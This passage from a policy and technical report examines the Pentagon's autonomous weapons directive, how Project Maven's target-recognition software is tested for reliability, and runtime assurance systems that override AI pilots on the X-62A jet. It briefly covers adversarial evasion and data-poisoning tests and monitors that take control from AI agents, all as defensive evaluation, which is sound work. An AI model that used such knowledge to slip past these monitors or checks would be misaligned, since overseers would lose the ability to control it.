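At launch the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because a person chose a particular formation. It is much less clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one after the formation breaks up. Just Security points out that the Pentagon has not specified how tightly bound a target group must be, but the definitions settle part of the question. If the drones have followed each tank since the formation broke up, they are arguably still attacking the group that the brigade selected.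 If they have lost track and are searching for anything that looks like the right model of tank, they are choosing targets from a general type, which is not a specific target group, so the swarm is operating as an autonomous weapon. Because it is attacking, the exemptions for defence don't apply, and commanders need senior approval to use it this way.

The swarm's designers could have the drones ask an operator what to do, which requires a working radio link and gives the tanks more time to hide. They could have the drones break off, but then an enemy could defeat the swarm by scattering. Or the service could put the swarm through senior review as an autonomous weapon. A commander could then authorise it in advance to attack any tank of that model within, say, two kilometres of the formation's last known position over the next 15 minutes.

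That last design would keep most of the swarm's military value with no human in the loop. It would also need much more evidence, because testers would have to show that the drones could tell enemy tanks from friendly ones and from farm machinery while an enemy was trying to fool them. Whichever design the service chooses, testers should check how it handles scattering, which is an obvious countermeasure.

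Just Security also finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully. Advance authorisation would make this clearer, because the commander would have knowingly accepted a search of the whole area.

### Criticism and the Pentagon's replies

Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, judged that the revised directive seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. That is largely right, and Horowitz hardly disputes it. He has complained that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed these weapons were prohibited, and that such myths were holding back their adoption. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow, without adding major new limits.

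Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. It complained, among other things, that outsiders cannot tell whether the directive's review works. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have been reviewed. In January 2023 a Pentagon official, asked whether any had, replied that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". That reply is weak because he could have given a number without naming a weapon. There may have been secret reviews, or every weapon so far may have fitted an exemption. Congress now requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the report goes to its defence committees and may not be made public.

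Critics also ask who decides whether a weapon needs review. In practice, much of this decision falls to the service that wants the weapon, since the working group advises on the question when a service asks. The answer can also depend on how the service intends to use the weapon, regardless of what it can do. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A drone of this kind counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, although a software update and a change of orders might be enough to make it an autonomous weapon. The directive does tell the Pentagon's acquisition office to have such exemptions documented.

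The other main complaint is that the directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government replied in a 2018 white paper that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" could suit every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship from missiles seconds away can't deliberate as long as someone planning a strike in a town should. But it should be possible for a weapon to fail a condition for approval, and the Pentagon has not published an example of a weapon with too little human judgment. The Pentagon could keep the flexible wording and publish worked cases, much as Horowitz did after leaving government.

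### The revision ordered in June 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December. The last clear evidence is from July 24, when Just Security described the update as pending. On December 2, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans for a new command to start operating drone forces by October 2027 but did not mention a revised directive. The omission is weak evidence, and the Pentagon may have finished the revision without announcing it. By law it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not have to tell the public.

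The arguments for revising the directive mostly concern software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. That could extend the directive's testing rules to software it doesn't currently cover. Just Security calls for a clearer definition of target groups and guidance on AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. Both proposals could make the directive stricter.

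Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 that a hasty update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that allies might then stop US forces from using their bases or airspace, and that an enemy who understood this could deliberately trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. That is a good reason to test against an enemy trying to embarrass the United States, as well as one trying to survive the attack. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had studied this kind of manipulation.

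Other senators had different worries. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new technology could make any policy outdated within six months, and that the policy had to account for what adversaries were doing. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said that the law was not keeping up and that "lethal decisions require a conscience". She was responsible for some of the AI provisions in the Senate's annual defence bill, which would write parts of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it again leaves the phrase undefined. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December.

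Horowitz was less worried about the revision, because he trusted the military to insist on weapons that work. The services do want reliable weapons, because with unreliable ones they lose battles and kill their own troops. They have less reason to insist on limits that make a weapon break off an attack, and those limits would be the easiest part of the directive to weaken for the sake of speed.

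## Project Maven's image recognition: how reliability is measured

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. Project Maven, the best-known software of this kind, finds objects such as tanks and ships in drone and satellite images. A person decides what to do about each object, so an error by Maven can lead to a strike on the wrong target but does not have to. General Chris Donahue, whose troops used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed that it was a weapons system, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Measuring how often such software errs mostly means counting, but the counts are easy to misread.

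### What Maven is and who runs it

The Pentagon began the project in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested, and the data analysis company Palantir became the main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme, Maven, from its main product, the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines Maven's detections with radar, intercepted signals and other data. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. The software draws a yellow box on the user's screen around each possible target it detects. The user can then compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack from the same screen.

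The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over Maven's image recognition in January 2023. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that it became a programme of record that November, which is an approved programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the Smart System move to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days. The image recognition may have stayed with the NGA, since *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, still listed Maven under the NGA that April.

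US forces used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but that figure relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. NATO (2026) reports that its own version reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026. The platform now also includes language models, which need different tests from the image detectors.

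### Defining the use and holding back data

To see how the testing works, suppose the NGA wants software that marks mobile missile launchers in satellite images so that an analyst can look at each one. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around the launchers. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, which may run to hundreds of millions, until its boxes and labels mostly match the human ones. Given a new image, the software then draws its own boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* quotes an article that put the cost of one planned round of labelling at more than $700 million.

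Before testing starts, someone has to write down which launchers the detector must find and which satellites, viewing angles, terrain, seasons and levels of camouflage it must handle. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible, and that they then couldn't hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries. The officials are now adding performance requirements and metrics before they award follow-on contracts. Skipping this step may have been reasonable for the sake of speed in a small experiment, but it left no agreed standard for judging whether Maven had failed.

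Next come the test images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to do operational testing of AI, describes four sets of data:

- Developers train the model on the training set.
- They use the validation set to check its progress and adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share a test set, on which both judge the finished model.
- Testers keep an independent test set to themselves. It has no item in common with the other three.

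The independent test set has to represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data, such as launchers under netting if the developers trained the model only on uncovered ones. Testers keep the set secret because a model can score well on familiar images by memorising them, and because developers who have seen the test images can tailor the model to them. Images should be split between training and testing by place and date rather than at random. A random split can put one frame of a drone video in the training set and a nearly identical frame, taken a second later, in the test set, which makes the score too high.

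Faulty training data can make a detector unreliable before testing begins. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of "giraffing", in which a model detects giraffes where there are none because its training set had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. A detector trained almost entirely on images containing launchers would likewise detect launchers that aren't there. Developers who lack real images, for instance of foreign launchers in snow, may generate artificial ones. The guidebook warns that training on artificial images works only if they share the relevant correlations with real images, and that usually nobody knows in advance which correlations matter.

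### Counting hits and false alarms

The detector either marks each object in the test images as a launcher or doesn't, and is either right or wrong. Testers calculate several measures from the resulting four counts. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real launchers that the detector marks. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it marks as launchers. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions, both alerts and non-alerts, that are correct.

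Accuracy is often the least useful of these measures, although it sounds like the most important. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. The model would be 99.99999 percent accurate but worthless, because it would miss every attack.

The detector gives every box a confidence score, and someone has to choose the score above which a box reaches the analyst's screen. Lowering that threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because the detector catches more launchers but also mistakes more fuel trucks for them. Some standard scores, such as F1, weight recall and precision equally, although according to the guidebook they are not equally important in most real missions. An analyst searching for launchers on the eve of a war might accept dozens of false alarms to find one more launcher,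 but someone drawing up a list of targets to strike should not. Testers therefore have to ask the users which error is worse, and check that the developers trained the model with the same priority.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the requirement is that the detector find at least 99 percent of launchers in the defined conditions, and that the test allows no misses. If the detector's true rate is R, the chance that it finds every launcher in n independent trials is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A detector that falls short of the requirement could still pass by luck, and testers want to keep that chance small. If they accept a 5 percent chance, their confidence C is 95 percent. They need the smallest n for which Rⁿ is no more than 1 − C, which is

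n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 launchers.

| Required detection rate | Trials without a miss, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so each extra nine of reliability requires ten times as many trials. The last row uses the one-in-a-million error rate from the Patriot example, which would require about three million encounters between a missile battery and friendly aircraft. Nobody can stage that many, so testers have to rely on simulation, and a simulator contains only the faults its builders thought to include.

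Testers can allow one miss if they decide to do so beforehand, but they then need 473 launchers instead of 299. Deciding afterwards invalidates the result, since it gives the detector a second chance to pass by luck. The 95 percent confidence level means that a detector below the required rate would fail this test at least 95 percent of the time, not that the detector has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

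All of this holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the test images resemble those the detector will process in use. Photographing one launcher 299 times on a sunny afternoon is much closer to running one trial than 299. Suppose a detector finds 99.9 percent of launchers on bare ground and 30 percent in snow. It has about a 74 percent chance of passing a 299-launcher test held entirely in summer. But in a region with snow on the ground a third of the time, it would find only about 77 percent of launchers.

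Testing every combination of conditions separately can take thousands of trials. Five kinds of terrain, four viewing angles and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, and 299 trials of each come to 17,940. The Pentagon's manual mentions combinatorial testing, which plans trials to cover the interactions between such factors systematically. Testers who use it to try fewer combinations assume that the detector behaves in an untried combination much as it does in similar ones they have tested. That assumption is less safe for learned software than for most machines. The Department of Defense guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

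An enemy makes reliability even harder to measure because he can choose the conditions the detector faces. If he discovers that it misses launchers parked beside buses, he will park them there, and the share of such scenes in the original test images will no longer show how often the detector will face them. The manual therefore calls for tests against deliberate evasion and "data poisoning", in which someone tampers with the training data. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but no formula predicts how many tricks an opponent will try.

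### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector can pass all these tests even if most of its alerts are false. Suppose it detects 95 percent of launchers, its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, and one object in 1,000 is a launcher. Among 100,000 objects, it marks 95 of the 100 launchers and 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9 percent, are correct, even though its overall accuracy is about 99 percent.

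The share of the detector's alerts that are right depends heavily on where the military uses it. In an area where one object in ten is a launcher, most alerts are right.

| Per 100,000 objects | 1 in 1,000 is a launcher | 1 in 10 is a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alerts | 999 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 9% | 91% |

The software and its error rates are the same in every column. A precision figure from a test is therefore almost meaningless unless the testers also report how common the targets were, and targets tend to be far more common in test sets than in the real world. To make half the alerts correct in the first column, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent without losing any detections.

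Base rates may also explain why two accounts of Maven's early days seem to conflict. A week into its first combat trials, in December 2017, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after the software had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be true if the first measures how well the software labelled objects that were there and the second measures how often its alerts were wrong over hours of mostly empty landscape.

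Human review is the usual answer to false alerts, but it can still let many through. Suppose an analyst correctly rejects 90 percent of the false alerts in the first column and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. That leaves about 90 launchers and 100 mistakes, so slightly more than half of the approved alerts are still wrong. The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the analyst's errors are unrelated to the software's. If the software misclassifies a fuel truck as a launcher, a tired analyst who sees the same blurred image with a yellow box around the truck may well make the same mistake.

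### Testing with operators

For this reason, the Pentagon's manual requires testing the people and the software together. Testers must check whether users can predict and interpret the software's behaviour, including outside the conditions in which it performs well, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers also measure response times and workload. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly noted that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations (CNAS, 2025).

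Manson's book quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He may have been right every time, but an observer could not distinguish him from an operator who would accept anything, and such an operator is not a safeguard. Testers can tell the difference by inserting known false alerts and counting how many the operator rejects. They can also compare how the analyst alone, the software alone, and the two together perform on the same images. If the pair does no better than the software, the human check adds little besides delay.

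The best-known test of the Smart System with soldiers measured output per person, not error rate. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. A team of 20 that handles the work of 2,000 has less time to look at each target.

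Giving the software narrower jobs is one way to keep the human check meaningful. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that in narrow uses operators still have a good intuition for what the results should look like, so they can second-guess the AI. But software restricted in this way can't do the broad searches for which people most need help.

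### When the world changes after fielding

A detector that passed every test can get worse even if its software stays the same, because the images change. Engineers call this drift. It can happen when the seasons change, a new satellite has a different camera, or the enemy repaints its vehicles. The detector is then working outside its operating conditions.

Maven abruptly faced unfamiliar conditions in February 2022, when US forces in Europe began using it to help Ukraine. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The military bought more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets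 by May, and on its busiest day it sent 267.

The Department of Defense manual requires a plan for monitoring fielded systems and methods that detect drift promptly. It also calls for test organisations to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. These measures apply the governability principle to software. Going back to an earlier version is a good remedy for a bad update, but it doesn't help when snow obscures the image, because the earlier version has the same limitation.

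Drift is hard to detect in the field because nobody there has correct labels to check the system's results against. Engineers can monitor the inputs, such as brightness or snow cover, and the outputs, such as the number of alerts per image and the average confidence score, and have people check a sample when either changes suddenly. But if an enemy starts hiding launchers under a new type of cover, the images look normal and the alerts become rarer, just as they would if the enemy had moved the launchers away.

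Once developers retrain the detector, the old test results no longer apply to it. The manual warns that training can produce different models from the same data, so even a model retrained on the same data should be tested. Programme managers must set criteria in advance for when a change triggers new operational testing. Rerunning thousands of stored images is quick, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as they can, but collecting and labelling new images of whatever changed is slow. In Ukraine the engineers had one night, so they could hardly have gathered 299 independent examples of tanks in snow, labelled them and kept them out of the training data. Fielding the new version anyway was probably right, because the old one barely worked and people reviewed the detections, but the case for it would be much weaker if the software were choosing targets by itself.

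Frequent updates also give a model that falls short of the standard more chances to pass by luck. If a vendor submits 20 versions whose true detection rate is just under 99 percent, and each takes a fresh 299-launcher test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Reusing one set of images is also a problem, because developers learn from each result which changes raise the score. The manual's remedies are to withhold the independent set from developers and to keep adding to it.

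### The published measurements

The most widely quoted figures for Maven date from early 2024. In *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article, York (2024) relayed Bloomberg's report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. York gives no sample sizes, so the margin of error can't be calculated. If soldiers and Maven had each been shown 100 tanks, the margin on the 24-point gap would be about 12 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The figures also omit false alarms and soldiers' accuracy in snow, which was presumably lower too.

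Even if the gap is accurate, the software may still be more useful than the soldiers because it can examine more images. The chief technology officer of a commercial satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. If soldiers have time for a tenth of the images, they find about 8 of every 100 tanks, while software that examines every image finds 60. This is the best argument for Maven, but it holds only if checking false alarms doesn't take up all the time the software saves.

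A model can be wrong while reporting high confidence, as a test of a different program showed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021 that an experimental Air Force target-recognition program had done well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, according to a later Military Times article. Because the testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, the result doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. But it shows why an operator shouldn't treat a high confidence score as evidence that the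 software is within its operating conditions.

These results are old by AI standards, and the software has very likely improved since. There appear to be no comparable public figures from 2025 or 2026. Officials and companies have since released mostly information about speed and scale, such as the numbers of targets struck and users. The NGA says Maven's models now match or outdo people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers, test conditions or description of the people used for comparison.

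Whether a model exceeds human performance depends greatly on which humans it is compared with. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts that researchers long used a human error rate of 5.1 percent as the mark to beat on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A more careful study later found that on the 590 object categories, out of 1,000 categories in total, the best human labeller had an error rate below 1 percent and beat the best models. A claim that Maven exceeds human performance could mean that it beats specialists with time to think, or that it beats a bored junior soldier on a night shift.

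Manson reports that engineers adapted Maven's algorithms, which they had built for tasks such as finding tanks in satellite images, to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships. The software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and the team showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025. But Manson told Bateman that the effort "fell flat to some extent", and she blamed much of this on late deliveries, rivalry between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone. The outcome is therefore only partly evidence about the software's accuracy.

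### When nobody knows the true answer

In intelligence work, testers often don't know which objects really are launchers, though everything described so far depends on their knowing. If a satellite photographs a long shape under a tarpaulin in a closed country, analysts may take years to find out what it was, or may never find out.

When testers don't know what an image shows, they commonly rely on the judgement of experienced analysts. Several analysts label the image separately, and testers treat the majority view as the truth. This is practical, but it measures agreement with analysts. If a detector correctly spots a launcher that all the analysts missed, testers count it as a false alarm, so the test cannot show that a detector is more accurate than the majority view. Testers can avoid this problem by photographing their own vehicles at a test range, where they know what each image contains.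 But these images are less realistic, because the owner of a real launcher tries to hide it.

Later confirmation from a second sensor, an informant or a site visit may also settle what the object was. These checks tend to follow alerts, however, so they provide far more information about false alarms than about misses. To find the misses, analysts must search images in which the detector marked nothing, which is tedious. In the earlier example, with one launcher per 1,000 objects, the detector missed 5 launchers and left 98,906 objects unmarked, so a reviewer would have to look at about 20,000 unmarked objects, on average, to find one miss.

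Testers can also check the confidence scores. A detector is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the objects it scores at 90 percent turn out to be launchers. The Air Force's program was badly calibrated. Calibration is especially valuable in intelligence because it lets an analyst combine an uncertain detection with other uncertain evidence. Checking it still requires true answers for a sample of the alerts, and a detector can lose its calibration when launchers become rarer or the terrain changes. An analyst should trust a score less over a forest if it was calibrated on desert images, but she can make that adjustment only if someone has told her which images were used.

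### Accreditation and standard methods

The NGA set up the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models programme, or AGAIM, to record that kind of information. It started as a pilot to assess the robustness and reliability of image-recognition models used for national security. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had written formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, gave this count when Maven had just passed 20,000 users, so it dates from about May 2025 and may well have grown.

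A model card is a short document that lists a model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance in various conditions. An analyst can use it to check, for example, whether anyone tested the detector on forests. Accreditation adds an official judgement that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. It provides assurance only if the agency is willing to refuse it, and to withdraw it when new images differ too much from those used in testing. Two accredited models was a small number for a system with thousands of users, though the slow start might equally mean that the agency was being strict.

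One body's accreditation may not be accepted by another. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, found that each military service sets its own thresholds for evidence, including sample sizes, acceptable statistical methods and which attacks to simulate. If the Navy wants to adapt software that the Air Force has certified, Navy testers do not even have to read the Air Force's results. Some repetition is useful, since a new use needs new evidence. But the method for calculating sample sizes is the same in every service, and a shared standard would save testers from arguing about it each time. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to create a team that will write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance and testing procedures. Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team.

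President Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires broader standard test methods from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence. These were due by October 3 and include methods for checking that a system meets its requirements and for making sure it continues to meet them in service. The methods had to go first to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review. They are to be published only "where appropriate", and some may be classified, so a lack of public documents would not prove that the agencies missed the deadline. An enemy could use the test images and the weaknesses they expose, which is a good reason to classify both. The case for keeping the required sample sizes and confidence levels secret is weaker.

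The memorandum also calls for a plan for a national security AI test range, if Congress provides the money. For image recognition, a range would give intelligence testers a large number of objects whose identity they know for certain, which is what they most often lack.

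## The X-62A test aircraft: limits and takeover built into the software

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. The Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses it to test machine-learning programs of the kind that may later fly uncrewed combat aircraft. An analyst can reject a false alert from Project Maven before anyone acts on it, but a mistake by software flying a jet can cause a crash within seconds. Much of the engineering therefore goes into limits and takeover mechanisms that work automatically.

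### The first AI flights and the dogfights

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, started the Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019, with dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft, as its test problem. Engineers call the programs that fly the aircraft "agents". They train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent fights a huge number of simulated battles and an algorithm adjusts it to repeat whatever earned a high score. In August 2020 an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so developers had to add one before the agents flew a real jet.

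Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 AI flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. Some were for ACE and others for a separate Air Force project on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the ACE agents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

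In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined speed, which would put them little more than a second apart. Two safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disengage the AI but never used it during the dogfights. Hefron, who would not say which side won, said that pilots had not needed to take control in the run-up to the dogfights either.

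The test school's commandant, James Valpiani, defined trust in an agent as "compliance with these well-codified norms" while achieving the aims of the fight, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI kept to all the training rules during the dogfights.

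The record before the dogfights is less clear. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes "near-zero" safety violations as a priority, which allows for some, and there appears to be no public count of breaches from that period. The agents had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, so breaking a limit would not necessarily have caused a crash. Obeying the limits did not guarantee sensible flying either. In early flights, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training.

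ACE flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began, but the Air Force's total is more likely to be right. By the formula used for Maven's detector, 21 flights without a takeover rule out only a takeover rate above about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even that is generous, because the flights did not test one fixed system. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing and could switch between versions of an agent in mid-air, so the results from one version are weak evidence about the next.

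The safety pilots' record is also only limited evidence that a human could take over in combat. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024)). A takeover mechanism fast enough to keep up with the agent also has to be software.

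### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance puts a simple, trusted program between the agent and the controls. Engineers then verify the simple program and do not have to prove that the agent is safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that they also don't have to repeat the proof each time someone changes the agent, which suits a programme that updates its software between flights. In its basic form, the system repeats four steps:

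1. The agent proposes a command, such as a roll to the left.
2. A monitor calculates where that command would take the aircraft over the next moment, then simulates a backup manoeuvre from that point.
3. If the simulated manoeuvre breaks no limit and ends in a condition that the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as circling at a constant height, the agent's command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise a switch sends the backup manoeuvre to the controls.

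The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, so checking that the aircraft is within its limits now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

In symbols, let x be the state of the aircraft, meaning its position, speed and attitude, and let A be the set of states that break no limit. Let φ(t, x) be the state the aircraft would reach after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from x. The safe set S is then

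S = { x : φ(t, x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0 }.

In words, a state is safe if the aircraft could begin the backup manoeuvre there and never break a limit afterwards. A computer can't simulate an endless flight, so in practice the monitor simulates T seconds and checks that the aircraft ends in a smaller set of states, B, from which engineers have already shown that it can stay safe:

φ(t, x) ∈ A for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B.

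Suppose the aircraft starts in S. The monitor passes a command only if the next state is also in S. Otherwise the backup manoeuvre takes over, which is known to work because the current state is in S. The aircraft therefore never leaves S. This argument doesn't depend on how the command was chosen, so it holds for a good agent, a bad one or a human pilot, provided the simulation is accurate.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has supervised human pilots in this way on US F-16s since 2014. Its backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

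### A worked example, and the price of a margin

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second towards a floor it must not cross. The system takes 0.5 seconds to respond, and the pull-up then gives the aircraft a net upward acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity. With v for the rate of descent, d for the delay and a for the acceleration, the height lost before the aircraft levels out is

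v × d + v² / (2a) = 100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 30) = 50 + 167 ≈ 217 metres.

The monitor must therefore act at least 217 metres above the floor. At 216 metres the aircraft has broken no limit, so it is still in A, but it has left S and will cross the floor whatever the system does.

| Rate of descent | Height needed to level out |
|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 67 m |
| 100 m/s | 217 m |
| 150 m/s | 450 m |
| 200 m/s | 767 m |

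The table also shows why a predictive monitor is better than a simple altitude alarm. An alarm that ignores speed has to be set for the fastest dive, so it would go off at 767 metres even if the aircraft were flying level.

The monitor needs to act above 217 metres, because the altimeter may be slightly wrong, or the aircraft may be banked and lose another 100 metres in the extra second it needs to roll upright. A wider margin makes a crash less likely but rules out manoeuvres that might win the fight. If the designers add 200 metres, an agent chasing an opponent down at 150 m/s must pull out 650 metres above the floor instead of 450. An opponent with a smaller margin can keep diving and get away, and if he learns where the agent always pulls out, he can plan around it.

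The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that an automatic pull-up is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the worked example, 1.5 seconds corresponds to 150 metres, so the 200-metre margin would be too wide for these pilots. Auto GCAS also has an off switch and a setting with smaller margins for low flying.

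### Runtime assurance on the X-62A

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Guardrails, a runtime assurance system, on the X-62A in September 2024. The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights with a human pilot at the controls, and told him to try to break the limits. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g.

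Guardrails does not switch abruptly from the pilot to the backup manoeuvre, which is a level 180-degree turn. It mixes the two:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

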